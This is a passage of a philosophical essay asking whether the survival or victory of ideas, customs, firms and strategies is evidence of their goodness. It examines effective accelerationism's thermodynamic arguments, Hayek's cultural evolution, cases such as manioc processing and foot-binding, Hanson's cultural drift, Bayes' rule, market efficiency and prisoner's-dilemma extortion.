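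Moral futurism differs from the more modest hope that people in the future will understand ethics better than we do. Someone with that hope might try to guess what those people will think and why. She would be interested in their reasons, and would disregard any opinions a dictator had forced on them.

Like Le, the moral futurist also has to say when the contest ends. Physicists expect the stars to burn out eventually and the universe to approach a state with no usable energy left to sustain life. If whatever prevails in the end is right, then a cold, dead universe is right. He can't sensibly pick an earlier date without some idea of what is worth having.

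### What driven matter does

Effective accelerationists draw a much more cheerful conclusion from thermodynamics. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) start from "dissipative adaptation", an idea from the physicist Jeremy England, and claim that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and converts it to more entropy. "Beff Jezos" is the pseudonym of the physicist Guillaume Verdon. Free energy is energy available to do work, and entropy is, very roughly, a measure of how far energy has spread out into forms that can't do work.

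The word "exponentially" comes from theorems that Christopher Jarzynski and Gavin Crooks proved in the late 1990s. In a simple case, they give the ratio of the chance that a process happens to the chance that it happens exactly in reverse, and this ratio grows exponentially with the energy dissipated. A process that dissipates ten units of energy (each unit is temperature times Boltzmann's constant) is e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely as its reverse. This is why ash and smoke don't turn back into logs. But it doesn't mean that a log is likely to burn, since logs can lie in a forest for years if nothing lights them. Nor do the theorems by themselves compare the chance that a log burns with the chance that it rots or becomes a table.

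England applied this reasoning to things that copy themselves. In a 2013 paper he showed that

q + Δs ≥ ln(g/δ)

where q is the heat released in making one copy, Δs is the change in entropy inside the system (both in natural units), g is the rate of copying, and δ is the rate at which a copy turns back into its ingredients. Suppose that something copies itself once an hour and that a copy would revert about once in ten years. Then g/δ is about 87,600, and the left-hand side must be at least 11.4. If it copied itself twice as fast, the minimum would rise to 12.1. Faster and more durable replicators therefore have to dissipate more, other things equal. It doesn't follow that things that dissipate more become better replicators. A car needs at least a certain amount of petrol to go fast, but we can't make it go faster by drilling a hole in the tank.

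England's later work does compare outcomes for matter that an outside source keeps supplying with energy, such as a chemical mixture under a flickering light. How likely an outcome is depends on how stable it is, how easy it is to reach, and how much energy the matter absorbs and dissipates on the way. If the other factors are equal, outcomes that involved more dissipation along the way can be more likely. Some simulated chemical mixtures have settled into states that are unusually good at absorbing energy. But driven matter can also end up absorbing less. When a singer shatters a wine glass with a high note, for example, the pieces no longer vibrate to that note. In 2021 England and his colleagues described a group of small flapping robots that settled into orderly patterns in which their own flapping jostled them least. This work describes a tendency that appears under certain conditions,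 and doesn't show that the universe favors intelligent life.

### From heat to a duty

*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a forum essay about the physics, describes the movement's core idea as a principle that favours ever more complex, intelligent and productive life, including "super-organisms" such as countries and markets. The steps in the *Notes* are roughly these:

1. Matter tends to arrange itself so that it captures free energy and turns it into entropy.
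2. Life, evolution and intelligence are examples of this tendency.
3. States and companies compete for resources much as organisms do, and capitalism is a form of intelligence that directs resources to where they help civilisation grow.
4. The universe therefore favours larger and smarter civilisations that capture more energy.
5. We should follow this "will of the universe" and speed it up.

England's results don't support the argument's first step as a general law. The argument also leaves out heredity when it moves on to living things. A bacterium that uses its sugar to grow will usually outcompete one that burns the same sugar and wastes the heat, so selection can favour organisms that waste less energy. Winter found that selection among companies works only if they keep doing what made them grow.

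*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* begins with matter that converts free energy to entropy but ends with smarter civilisations that convert it "to utility", which is very different. A burning 50-gram candle gives off about 80 watts, or 1,600 watts per kilogram, while a person at rest gives off less than two watts per kilogram. If the aim were to turn free energy into entropy, we should prefer candles to people and forest fires to hospitals. The possibility that intelligent beings will one day capture the energy of whole stars doesn't change this, because starlight that falls on bare rock turns into waste heat almost as thoroughly as starlight that a civilisation uses first.

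Even if the universe did tend towards larger civilisations, we would still need a reason to help it do so. Gravity pulls everything downwards, but that doesn't make it wrong to build stairs. A reader commenting on the *Notes* imagines a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but refuses because he says the universe wills that her body return its nutrients to the soil. He is right about what would happen to her body, but that gives her no reason to die. The proponents of e/acc also have to explain why their help is needed if growth is overwhelmingly likely anyway. They can reply that we should want it sooner, but they can't show from physics that sooner is better.

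Jezos and bayeslord seem to care about more than energy. They say we needn't worry about "zombie" intelligences (ones without consciousness) because conscious minds will have an evolutionary advantage. They suggest that consciousness appears naturally once intelligence passes some threshold, but they don't show that it does. *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a commentary on LessWrong, treats the claim about zombies as a central point of disagreement and rejects the accusation that Jezos doesn't care about consciousness. If he does care, he has a standard that doesn't come from thermodynamics, because he would evidently regret a galaxy full of unconscious machines even though it might capture as much energy as one full of conscious beings.

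The *Notes* also use biology to argue against regulation. According to a theorem of R. A. Fisher's, selection raises the average fitness of a population at a rate that depends on how much fitness varies within it. Jezos and bayeslord conclude that we should encourage variety and that governments slow progress by suppressing it. We can see the effect with the two self-copying programs. If half the copies grow by 5% a round and half by 3%, the average rate rises from 4% to about 4.01% after one round. If the rates are 9% and −1%, the average again starts at 4% but rises to about 4.24%. (Fisher's theorem applies to variation that offspring inherit, and it isolates the effect of selection from changes in the environment.)

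But selection uses up variety. Once the faster program makes up 98% of the copies, little variation is left, so the average hardly rises. Someone who wants a market to stay varied may therefore have to stop the leading firm from buying all its rivals, which is a kind of regulation. The theorem is also about fitness rather than goodness, so it would apply just as well to strains of malaria.

The *Notes* have a better argument against central control, one that doesn't depend on the will of the universe. Information gets lost as it moves up a hierarchy, regulators rely on models that are too simple, and one corrupt official at the top does more damage than one in a system with many centres. These concerns are reasonable, and we can test them by looking at what regulators do.

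### Growth that benefits people

The investor Marc Andreessen relies mostly on this more ordinary kind of argument in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He lists Beff Jezos and bayeslord among his "patron saints" and borrows Land's idea of a techno-capital machine, but says the machine works for us. He argues that technology and markets produce growth, that growth improves people's lives, and that societies that stop growing eventually fight over what they have.

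There is a lot of evidence that growth has benefited people. Around 1800, roughly four in ten children died before age five, and today about four in a hundred do. Growth wasn't the only cause, since clean water and vaccines also took public effort, but it paid for much of that effort. In this argument, the good is children's survival, and growth is a means to it. If some kind of growth harms people, the same argument gives us a reason to stop it. Leaded petrol made engines run better but damaged children's brains, so getting rid of it was an improvement even if it reduced output.

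Andreessen also argues that slowing down artificial intelligence will lead to deaths that the technology could have prevented. This is a legitimate consideration, but we have to weigh it against others. Suppose that a new drug would save 10,000 people a year and that testing it takes a year. If there is a 5% chance that the untested drug would kill 500,000 people, and the test would reveal this, then the delay would cause at most 10,000 deaths and the test would prevent 25,000 on average. If the chance were 1%, the test would prevent only 5,000 on average, and skipping it might be better. People could dispute these numbers, as they do with real drugs, but nobody would think it relevant which choice turns more free energy into entropy.

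Verdon has continued to present the physics and the ordinary arguments together. A later interview on the podcast Manifold has a segment of more than twenty minutes on e/acc's physics, and others on the benefits of scaling up intelligence and on the centralisation of power. The two kinds of argument lead to the same conclusion as long as capturing more energy makes people better off. But suppose that a new industry doubled the world's use of energy and left everyone sicker and poorer. We should then shut it down according to Andreessen's argument, but build more of it according to the thermodynamic one.

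## Whether surviving rules and cultures deserve trust

Andreessen defends markets by pointing to what they do for people. The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek adds a historical argument in *The Fatal Conceit* (1988). He argues that the moral rules behind markets, such as respecting property and keeping contracts, have reached us through a long process of selection among groups, so we should be slow to give them up. His argument is only about rules that have survived. He doesn't claim that the universe favours growth, and he denies that there are laws of history that would let us predict the future.

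### Rules that nobody designed

Hayek's account has roughly five steps:

1. Human beings evolved in small bands, with instincts for sharing and for pursuing common aims.
2. Some groups happened to adopt rules that went against these instincts, for example by letting people own things separately and trade with strangers.
3. The people who followed the rules didn't understand what the rules did, and often disliked them.
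4. Groups with more useful rules became richer and more numerous, took in outsiders and displaced other groups.
5. The rules spread as these groups grew, because children and newcomers learned them by imitation.

Suppose one fishing village divides every catch equally and turns strangers away, while another lets each fisherman sell his catch to anyone. If storms ruin the fishing further up the coast, the price of fish rises in the second village, and its fishermen catch more to sell, even if they don't know about the storms. Hayek thinks prices let people use far more information than any one of them could collect, so the trading village can support more people. Its inhabitants may still feel it is mean to sell fish to a neighbour instead of giving it to him. Hayek accepts that they will feel this, but argues that if everyone treated his neighbour as himself, comparatively few people could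 "be fruitful and multiply".

A rule that has lasted may do something useful that nobody has noticed, but that doesn't make it a good rule. For example, a tribe might require every young man to join a raid before he marries. The rule could help the tribe grow by taking its neighbours' land and cattle, and the neighbours would object to it for that reason.

Hayek says it would be wrong to assume that every rule that has evolved helps people survive. In his view, economists have to show how particular rules do so. But he thinks understanding cultural evolution is a reason to give established rules the benefit of the doubt and to put the burden of proof on reformers.

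### Cockroaches and property

Hayek says explicitly that he doesn't mean to infer what is good from what has survived. He doesn't claim that the traditions selected in this way are necessarily good, any more than he claims that cockroaches "have moral value" because they have lasted so long. His defence of market rules, he says, depends on what would happen without them. It can be set out as follows:

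Premise 1: Without rules such as those of property and contract, people could not keep up the worldwide cooperation that now feeds them.

Premise 2: If that cooperation broke down, a large part of mankind would face poverty and death.

Conclusion: We should not discard these rules.

The argument also needs the premise that mass poverty and death are very bad, which hardly anyone will dispute. It doesn't rely on property's survival to show that property is good, since it would work just as well if a committee had invented property last century. Socialists can challenge the first premise by showing that some other arrangement would feed as many people. Hayek admits that if they were right about the facts, we might be obliged to distribute incomes according to moral principles.

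He is less careful elsewhere. In his introduction he writes that if humankind owes its existence to one way of behaving, it doesn't have the option of choosing another merely because the visible effects seem pleasant. But a sailor may owe his life to a raft and still climb aboard a ship when one arrives. What we owe to market rules in the past doesn't settle whether we could now do without some of them, and for that we need evidence about the alternatives. (The historian Bruce Caldwell has suggested that Hayek's editor, W. W. Bartley, may have written much of the book, so we can't be sure that every sentence is Hayek's.)

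In *More Fatal Conceits*, the economist Robin Hanson notes that Hayek concedes that powerful governments have repeatedly stifled trade in the later periods of civilisations, and that cultural evolution also seems to have produced the modern interest in socialism. Someone who trusted whatever cultural evolution produced would have to trust these too. Hanson concludes that Hayek really relies on economic theory, and on the fact that places and periods with more capitalism have tended to be richer. *The Evolution of the Market*, which agrees with Hayek that nobody could have designed the market, likewise finds a serious problem in explaining the market by evolution and then arguing against interference with it. Hayek might reply that governments distort selection by using force, but the groups in his own story probably didn't always displace others peacefully.

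### Why would anyone keep the rule?

Hayek says that cultural evolution "operates largely through group selection", which means that rules spread because they help the groups that follow them. The economist Viktor Vanberg objects in *Spontaneous Market Order and Social Rules* (1986) that this doesn't explain why individuals keep the rules. A rule may benefit a group even though each member would do better by breaking it while the others keep it. Economists usually explain the spread of money by what each user gains, since anyone who accepts coins can trade more easily, but many moral rules bring no such gain to the people who keep them.

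Suppose that two villages have 100 people each, and that 80 people in the first village and 20 in the second keep a rule against overgrazing the common pasture. Each person leaves 1 successor, plus half the share of the village that keeps the rule, minus 0.1 if he keeps it himself. In the first village, keepers therefore leave 1.3 successors each and breakers leave 1.4. In the second, keepers leave 1.0 and breakers 1.1. After one generation the results are as follows:

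| | Share of keepers before | Share of keepers after | Population after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First village | 80% | 78.8% | 132 |
| Second village | 20% | 18.5% | 108 |
| Both together | 50% | 51.7% | 240 |

The rule becomes more common overall because the village where most people keep it grows faster. Hayek's argument depends on this effect. But the rule becomes less common within each village, and if nothing else changes, it will eventually disappear from both. It can last if people who keep it regularly leave to found new villages together, or if villagers punish overgrazing severely enough to make it unprofitable.

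Punishment probably explains why many rules survive, but it can keep almost any rule going. If everyone who refuses to wear a green hat loses his grazing rights, people will wear green hats, and the custom may last for centuries without benefiting anybody. So although punishment is the best answer to Vanberg's objection, it makes a rule's survival weaker evidence that the rule is useful.

Another possible answer is that rules can spread without people dying out or multiplying. *The Evolution of the Market* suggests explaining how rules, rather than groups of people, survive and replicate. But then it matters whom people copy. If they copy whoever is doing best in their own village, they will copy people who break the rule, but if they copy a richer village, they may adopt its rule. David Ramsay Steele (1987), in *Hayek's Theory of Cultural Group Selection*, calls Hayek's theory "scarcely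 tenable". He thinks that earlier liberals whom Hayek cites as predecessors, such as David Hume and Carl Menger, meant a different process, in which people try things out and keep what works.

Vanberg also argues that every market operates under particular rules about what people may do, so there is no market "as such". If so, we can't simply rely on competition to select good rules, because whether its results are good depends partly on the rules already in force. For example, if the rules let firms dump waste in a river, firms will dump it to compete.

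### Bitter manioc

The best-known case for trusting tradition comes from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). The University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* reprints his account. Manioc, or cassava, is a starchy root that many people in the tropics live on. Bitter varieties release cyanide when eaten. The cyanide also protects the plants from insects and helps them grow well in poor soil. Most indigenous growers in Amazonia prefer the more toxic kinds despite the extra work, according to Wilson and Dufour's *Reliance Upon a Toxic Staple Crop* (2017).

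Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon spend about a quarter of their day processing roots that contain cyanide. They scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the liquid, starch and fibre. They boil the liquid to make a drink, but leave the starch and fibre for two more days before baking them. Each stage removes some of the cyanide.

Henrich imagines a mother who drops the steps that seem pointless. She finds that boiling alone removes the bitter taste and that nobody gets a stomach ache, so she spends the time she saves looking after her children. Years later, members of her family develop swollen necks or lose the use of their legs. She would have had great difficulty discovering the danger herself. If the illness takes ten years to appear, she would see nothing wrong even in a careful five-year trial, and she has probably never met anyone with it because everyone around her follows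 the full procedure. Henrich calls such a procedure causally opaque, meaning that people can't readily tell what each step does.

The mother has a good reason to keep following the steps even though nobody can explain them to her. But we call the tradition good because it prevents paralysis, which is terrible. The tradition's age is only evidence that it might prevent a harm like this.

Henrich thinks that people keep such traditions going because they tend to copy others faithfully. Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, suggest a simpler explanation. The early, laborious steps have obvious benefits, since they remove the bitterness and prevent immediate sickness. The last step, waiting, takes little effort. Darna Dufour, who had done most of the research on the subject, told them that the wait gives the bread a sourdough taste and a better texture, and that people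 often remarked on how well a woman made it. Mercier and Morin admit that the Tukanoans may have acquired this taste from always making their bread that way. They propose offering bread made with and without the wait to people from other cultures to see which they prefer.

If Mercier and Morin are right, the step still protects the family, but perhaps only as a side effect. In the terms used for Sober's sieve, selection for taste would have led to selection of a safe recipe. The tradition would be less reliable than it looks, because families might stop waiting if they came to prefer blander bread.

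Other manioc growers have understood the danger. A reader of Mercier and Morin's post quotes the Swedish doctor Hans Rosling, who investigated an outbreak of paralysis in Mozambique in 1981. Everyone there knew that manioc needed three days of processing. But the harvest had failed and the government was paying record prices for processed manioc, so poor farmers sold all they had, came home hungry and ate roots straight from the field.

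A useful tradition can also come with a false explanation. Naskapi hunters in Labrador used to heat a caribou's shoulder blade over coals and read the cracks as a map of where to hunt. Henrich suggests that the cracks were more or less random and that this helped, because hunters who kept returning to the site of their last success would have taught the caribou to avoid it. Nobody seems to have tested whether the ritual improved the hunting. Even if it did, its survival wouldn't be evidence that bones can reveal where caribou are.

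### Foot-binding

Foot-binding in China lasted for about a thousand years. According to Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, when a girl was about six to eight, her family bent her four smaller toes under her foot, forced the sole towards the heel and bandaged the foot tightly day and night to produce a bowed foot about four inches long. The pain lasted for years. Some girls developed ulcers or gangrene, and perhaps one in ten died. *A Pilot Study on Gait Kinematics of Old Women with Bound Feet* describes survivors who found it hard to squat or rise from a chair, while *Functional Adaptation of the Calcaneus in Historical Foot Binding* reports that some country women, who had to manage without servants, learned to dance and ride bicycles.

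Footbinding probably began among dancers at the imperial court. Ambitious families imitated it, and by the Ming dynasty (1368–1644) it was normal. People falsely claimed that it improved women's health and fertility, but the reason they nearly always gave for it was that a girl couldn't marry well otherwise. This was often true, and Mackie uses it to explain how the custom could last even if most families would have been better off without it.

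Suppose that parents rate their daughter's future at 10 if she marries with natural feet, at 7 if she marries with bound feet, and at 0 if she doesn't marry. Every family with a son accepts bound feet, and a share p of them also accept natural feet. The expected values for the parents are:

- if they bind her feet: 7
- if they don't: 10p

If only 5% of families accept natural feet, leaving a girl's feet alone is worth 0.5 and binding them is worth 7, so loving parents will bind them. They would all prefer a world in which nobody did it, but no family can bring that about alone. Binding becomes the worse choice only when more than 70% of families accept natural feet. A fine worth 2 would make little difference, since binding would still be worth 5. The Manchu rulers of China tried to ban the custom in 1665, with severe penalties, and failed completely.

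In 1874 some missionaries founded a society whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. Within such a group nearly everyone accepts natural feet, so members can leave their daughters' feet alone without waiting for 70% of the country to agree. The group needs only enough families for their children to find husbands and wives. A later society acquired 300,000 members. Campaigners also publicised the harm that binding did and let people know that foreigners disapproved. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Peking, the proportion of bound women fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and to zero in 1919. (The last figure presumably describes young girls, since older women's feet could not recover.)

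Mackie's explanation of how footbinding began, as a way for emperors to keep their many consorts faithful, is more speculative. The anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates have also questioned whether marriage kept the custom going. After interviewing large numbers of elderly village women, they argued in 2017 that binding kept young girls sitting still at spinning and other handwork, and that it ended when factories made the work unprofitable. If so, the custom did have a hidden use. But the household gained from it at the girls' expense, so a reformer who discovered this use would have had another reason to object.

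China's population grew several times over during the centuries of foot-binding, so by Hayek's measure the groups that practised it did well. That doesn't show that binding helped them, since a harmful custom can survive alongside useful ones, as a harmful gene can. In 1800 a mother who doubted the custom would have heard much the same advice as Henrich's Tukanoan mother did about processing manioc, that earlier generations had always done this and must have had their reasons. Both customs were old, so she couldn't have used their age to judge which to keep. She could have learned more from families that didn't practise binding. Manchu women and many poor women who worked in the fields didn't bind their feet, and they still raised healthy children, whereas Henrich mentions no community that lived on unprocessed bitter manioc and stayed well.

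### Hanson on cultural drift

The economist Nathan Nunn argues that relying on tradition can be an effective strategy, but that traditions change slowly and may stop being useful when the world changes. Hanson worries instead that our norms now change too quickly for selection to correct them.

Hanson wrote in *I Fear Maladaptive Culture* (May 2024) that norms are changing rapidly and that cultural evolution, more than reason, drives most of the change. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* outlines a talk he gave on the same theme that year at Manifest, a forecasting conference. Hanson thinks that selection between cultures matters more than selection within them, just as he thinks selection between species matters more than selection within a species. Over the last two centuries, many separate cultures have merged into a few, and famine and war destroy fewer of them. *More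 Fatal Conceits*, probably from 2024 or later, applies the same idea to Hayek and adds that both norms and surroundings now change faster.

Harmful mutations are much more likely to take over a small population than a large one, and Hanson expects something similar with cultures. If a thousand isolated peoples each try a new norm and it ruins a hundred of them, the others carry on, but a single world culture that adopts a ruinous norm has no other culture to copy.

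Hanson calls a norm "maladaptive" if it makes a culture less likely to last. Norms that lead to low birth rates are an obvious example. A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to maintain its numbers. At 1.4, a population of 100 million would shrink to about 13 million after five generations. A group the size of the Amish, with 400,000 members and six children per woman, would grow to about 76 million in the same time if all its children stayed. These are only projections, and birth rates and loyalties often change. But they show how norms that most people now share could become rare without anyone refuting them.

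As a result, Hanson now regards his own culture as broken. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes an essay in which he says that he had wanted to assume, like most people, that his culture would probably serve him well because it existed. His reasoning is consistent, because a culture's existence is a sign of its usefulness only if selection would have removed a worse one.

Hanson's view that reason has proved "quite inadequate" for changing morals without making a culture less adaptive is harder to accept. The campaign against foot-binding changed a thousand-year-old custom in about a generation. Reformers identified the harm, compared China with other countries and used a pledge to help families stop together. There is little sign that this made Chinese culture less likely to survive. Hanson could answer that China was under pressure from stronger foreign powers, so competition between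 cultures also played a part. This is partly true, but the reformers came up with the pledge, not the foreign powers.

Weaker selection also has benefits. One of Hanson's readers observes that since 1945 the great powers have largely prevented wars of conquest, so badly run states survive where stronger neighbours would once have conquered them. The same reader thinks this has spared people tremendous suffering. A culture may decay more easily without invasions, but few of its members would want an invasion to test it.

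### What we want and what we must accommodate

In *Long Views Are Competitive* (probably from 2021 or later, since it discusses a two-year pandemic), Hanson distinguishes what we want from what we must accommodate to get it. Hanson thinks that the further ahead we look, the more competition limits what we can achieve. Someone who cares only about the next 24 hours can fall in love and make art without working or even eating, but someone who cares about the next decade needs a job. Similarly, a firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals will probably last another year, but is less likely to last for decades.

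After describing what tends to persist, Hanson recommends that people who care about the distant future pay more attention to competition, decide which competitors to side with, and plan how to win. This advice is conditional on what they already want. It implies that someone who wants open inquiry to flourish in a thousand years should find out what would keep it alive, but not that she should switch to wanting whatever will win.

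A reader replied that we might do better to focus on futures with little competition. If fierce competition would lead to the same outcome whatever we did, our choices matter only where competition is weak. This is a good reply if fierce competition does fix the outcome, but it may leave several outcomes possible, as it did with the bacteria that beat one another in a circle.

Hanson also wants capitalism to run most things, because he thinks it is now the strongest force keeping cultures adaptive, and he suggests measures such as paying parents to raise children who turn out to be profitable. He argues that our shared values are not so precious, since they are drifting so fast into maladaptation. This doesn't follow. If kindness to strangers became rarer every decade, we would have reason to expect less of it and perhaps to protect it, but not to think it had been worth less all along.

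Suppose two countries start out equally rich. One spends so much on caring for frail old people that its yearly growth falls from 2% to 1.5%. After 200 years the other country is about 2.7 times as rich, and might be able to dominate the first. Anyone who values the care has to take this seriously, since a conquered country may be unable to provide it. They might look for cheaper ways to provide it, or for allies. But slower growth isn't evidence that the old people's comfort was unimportant.

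A custom has to last to do good over a long period, so its survival can matter a great deal. If we can add up benefits over time, a custom that does 10 units of good a year for 200 years does 2,000 units, while one that does 1 unit a year for 5,000 years does 5,000. Hanson could fairly object that people who compare only the yearly figures ignore most of what is at stake. But survival adds no good if a custom does none in any year, and if the custom harms people, as foot-binding did, the harm grows the longer it lasts.

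## When winning is evidence of goodness

A traveller seems sensible when she picks a restaurant that has lasted thirty years because she thinks bad restaurants usually close. Harmful customs, however, can last as long as useful ones, so the age of foot-binding was no reason to keep it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much this difference matters.

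### Bayes' rule

We first need a standard of goodness that doesn't mention winning, such as honesty towards customers. If G means that a system is good and W means that it won, the probability that a winner is good is

P(G | W) = P(W | G) P(G) / [P(W | G) P(G) + P(W | not G) P(not G)]

Suppose 100 honest firms and 100 dishonest ones enter a market, and 60 of the honest firms and 20 of the dishonest ones are still trading ten years later. Learning that a firm survived raises the probability that it is honest from 50% to 75%. If we swap the two survival rates, the probability falls to 25%. If both kinds of firm survive equally often, it stays at 50%, however hard it was to survive, just as lottery winners are no better than the losers even though very few people win.

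The result also depends on how many firms were honest to begin with. If only 20 of the 200 firms had been honest, 12 honest firms and 36 dishonest ones would have survived, so a survivor would probably be dishonest. Failure doesn't prove that a firm was dishonest either, since a third of the firms that closed in the original market (40 of 120) were honest.

Several wins can be much stronger evidence than one. If honest firms pass each of three tests three times as often as dishonest ones, passing all three raises the probability that a firm is honest from 50% to 96%. But the tests have to be independent. A firm that survives three recessions because the same minister rescues it each time has passed only one test, which is of its friendship with the minister.

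We also need to estimate the survival rates, because simply assuming that good systems win more often assumes most of the conclusion. We can judge some past winners and losers by our standard and count them, or we can study how the contest works. Economists took the second approach when they asked which markets let traders with accurate beliefs survive, as did Hayek when he explained what the rules of property and contract do.

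### What a competitive market rewards

Economists have proved that market competition can yield something of value. According to the first welfare theorem, which Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu put into its modern form in the early 1950s, markets in equilibrium are Pareto efficient under certain conditions. Equilibrium means that people can buy and sell as much as they want at the going prices, and Pareto efficiency means that no rearrangement of goods and work could benefit one person without harming another.

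The proof starts with a rearrangement that would benefit Ann and harm nobody. Ann's new basket of goods must cost more than she can afford at the market prices, because otherwise she would already have bought it. Everyone else's new basket must cost at least as much as their present one, because otherwise they could have bought it and spent the change on something else they wanted. So the new baskets together cost more than the present ones. But firms are already producing whatever is worth most at these prices, so they can't produce goods worth more, which makes the rearrangement impossible.

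The proof requires that nobody is big enough to influence prices, that everything people care about has a price, that buyers know what they are buying, and that people always want a little more of something. When these conditions hold, a firm's survival is good evidence that its customers value what it makes at least as much as anything else the same labour and materials could have produced.

Winning can stop being evidence of goodness if one of the conditions fails. Suppose that buyers value a roll of cloth at £12. One mill can make it for £8, but doing so causes £5 of damage to a fishery downstream, which the mill doesn't pay for. A cleaner mill can make the cloth for £11. The dirty mill will drive the clean one out of business, even though each of its rolls leaves people £1 worse off overall and each roll from the clean mill would have left them £1 better off. If the government charges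 £5 a roll for the damage, the clean mill wins. This change in the rules reverses the result even if the owners' characters stay the same.

Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem doesn't show that the outcome is fair. If Ann owns 99 loaves and Bob owns one, and both want as much bread as they can get, the outcome is efficient, because Bob can't gain a loaf unless Ann loses one. The economist Amartya Sen observed that an economy can be efficient in this sense and still be disgusting. The drought market that sent water to a swimming pool rather than to a thirsty household may have been efficient too. A companion theorem shows that, under further conditions, a market can reach any efficient outcome if someone first redistributes what people own. So a person can admire markets for their efficiency and still object to who owns what.

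### Ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma

In a market, buyers can refuse to deal with a seller they dislike, but many other contests reward those who take advantage of people who trust them. The standard model of such a contest is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Each player therefore scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score less when they both defect than when they both cooperate.

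Suppose now that the same two players meet for ten rounds. A player who follows the strategy called tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the other player did in the round before. Against someone who always defects, she gets nothing in the first round and 1 point in each of the other nine, while he gets 5 and then nine more. He wins by 14 to 9. The totals for each pairing are as follows:

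| | Points against tit-for-tat | Points against constant defection |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 |
| Constant defection | 14 | 10 |

A constant defector never loses a match, and a tit-for-tat player never wins one, because she defects only after her opponent has. But if a share x of the population plays tit-for-tat, everyone else always defects, and people meet at random, the average scores are

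tit-for-tat: 30x + 9(1 − x) = 9 + 21x

constant defection: 14x + 10(1 − x) = 10 + 4x

Tit-for-tat earns more than defectors when 17x is greater than 1, where x is its share of the population, so it needs a share above about 6%. If strategies spread in proportion to their scores, it then takes over, even though it never outscores its opponent in any match. Below 6% it dies out. Because the outcome depends on how common tit-for-tat was at the start, a defector's victory over a very small group of cooperators would be poor evidence that cooperation doesn't work.

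In the early 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod held two tournaments in which people submitted computer programs to play the repeated game. The first had 14 entries and a program that moved at random, and each match lasted 200 rounds. Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit-for-tat, had the highest average score. The top eight programs were all "nice", meaning that they never defected first, and none of the others were. Axelrod published the results and invited new entries. Tit-for-tat won again, against 61 other submissions, although the entrants knew it had won the first tournament. All but one of the top fifteen programs in the second tournament were nice.

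These results are impressive, but tit-for-tat isn't the best strategy against every set of opponents. Against someone who always defects, it is better to defect from the start. Axelrod found that a more forgiving program, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won his first tournament if anyone had entered it. It came 24th when someone entered it in the second tournament. Forgiveness also becomes more useful if players make mistakes. After one accidental defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting and average 2.5 points a round instead of 3.

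Axelrod also simulated what would happen if successful programs became more common. One program that wasn't nice did well at first by exploiting weak opponents, but it helped drive them out and then died out itself. Exploitation would have looked much better if the simulation had stopped early.

It also matters whether the players know when the game will end. If they know that there are ten rounds, a player can follow tit-for-tat for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, when nobody can retaliate. Against an ordinary tit-for-tat player this scores 32 points, two more than cooperating throughout. Once everyone does this, a player can score more by defecting in the ninth round too, and selection can eliminate cooperation round by round, from the last to the first. With these payoffs, nobody can gain by defecting against tit-for-tat if there is always at least a two in three chance of another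 round.

### Extortion

For many years most people who studied the game thought that no simple strategy could guarantee a player more than a partner who adapted to it. William Press and the physicist Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that some can. An extortioner in their sense decides by chance, with odds that depend only on the previous round. In one of their examples the chance that she cooperates is:

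- 11/13 if both players cooperated
- 1/2 if she cooperated and her partner defected
- 7/26 if she defected and her partner cooperated
- 0 if both defected

In a long game, her average gain above the 1 point a round that each player gets for mutual defection will then be three times her partner's, whatever he does. If he always cooperates, she averages about 3.73 points a round and he averages 1.91. If he always defects, they both average about 1. A partner who cares only about his own score will therefore cooperate every time and let her take most of the gains.

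An extortioner never does worse than her partner in the long run, so someone who judged players by their matches would rank her highly. She does much worse among other extortioners. Each one's gain would have to be three times the other's, which is possible only if neither gains anything, so they both average 1 point. In a population of extortioners and people who always cooperate, extortion spreads until about 44% of the population practises it. By then everyone averages about 2.5 points, compared with 3 when everyone cooperated. Among tit-for-tat players, extortion can't spread, because they earn 3 from each other and an extortioner earns only 1 from them.

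Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze confirmed in 2013 that extortion is unstable in evolving populations. Christian Hilbe, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found in the same year that extortion does poorly in large populations, although it can help cooperation emerge by displacing constant defectors. It does better in very small populations. If there are only two players, your partner is also your only rival, so you can get ahead by hurting him more than yourself, as the firm did when it sold a fifth barrel of spring water.

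In a 2014 experiment by Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski, volunteers played against either extortionate or generous strategies. The extortionate strategies outscored every person they met but earned less than the generous ones. Many people refused to cooperate fully with an extortioner, even though refusing lowered their own scores. Winning every match was therefore evidence that a strategy reduced both players' earnings.

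### Millidge on where human values came from

If cooperation can win, perhaps competition explains why people have good values. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued this in a talk in San Diego in December 2025, responding to a fear that the blogger Scott Alexander had described in his 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch". Alexander used Moloch, an ancient god to whom people were said to sacrifice their children, as a name for the pressure on competitors to give up whatever they value to keep up. If vast numbers of AIs competed for resources, any value that didn't help them multiply might disappear.

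Millidge replies that our own values came from this kind of competition. People who help one another are stronger than people who fight alone, so selection favoured affection and friendship. Anger makes us punish cheats, and he thinks envy helps stop anyone from becoming powerful enough to ignore everybody else. Societies then turned these drives into ideals they could teach, such as charity, honour and justice. He gives liberalism as a later example, since it lets people who disagree about religion or politics work together, and liberal societies outcompeted most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

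He also doubts that fierce competition makes everything alike. Plankton compete intensely in water that is much the same everywhere, yet there are many kinds of plankton. When one species becomes common, others can benefit from specialising in beating it, and no organism has enough energy to be the best at everything. This is a good reply to someone who expects a single type to take over, but variety doesn't imply goodness, since there are many kinds of parasite too.

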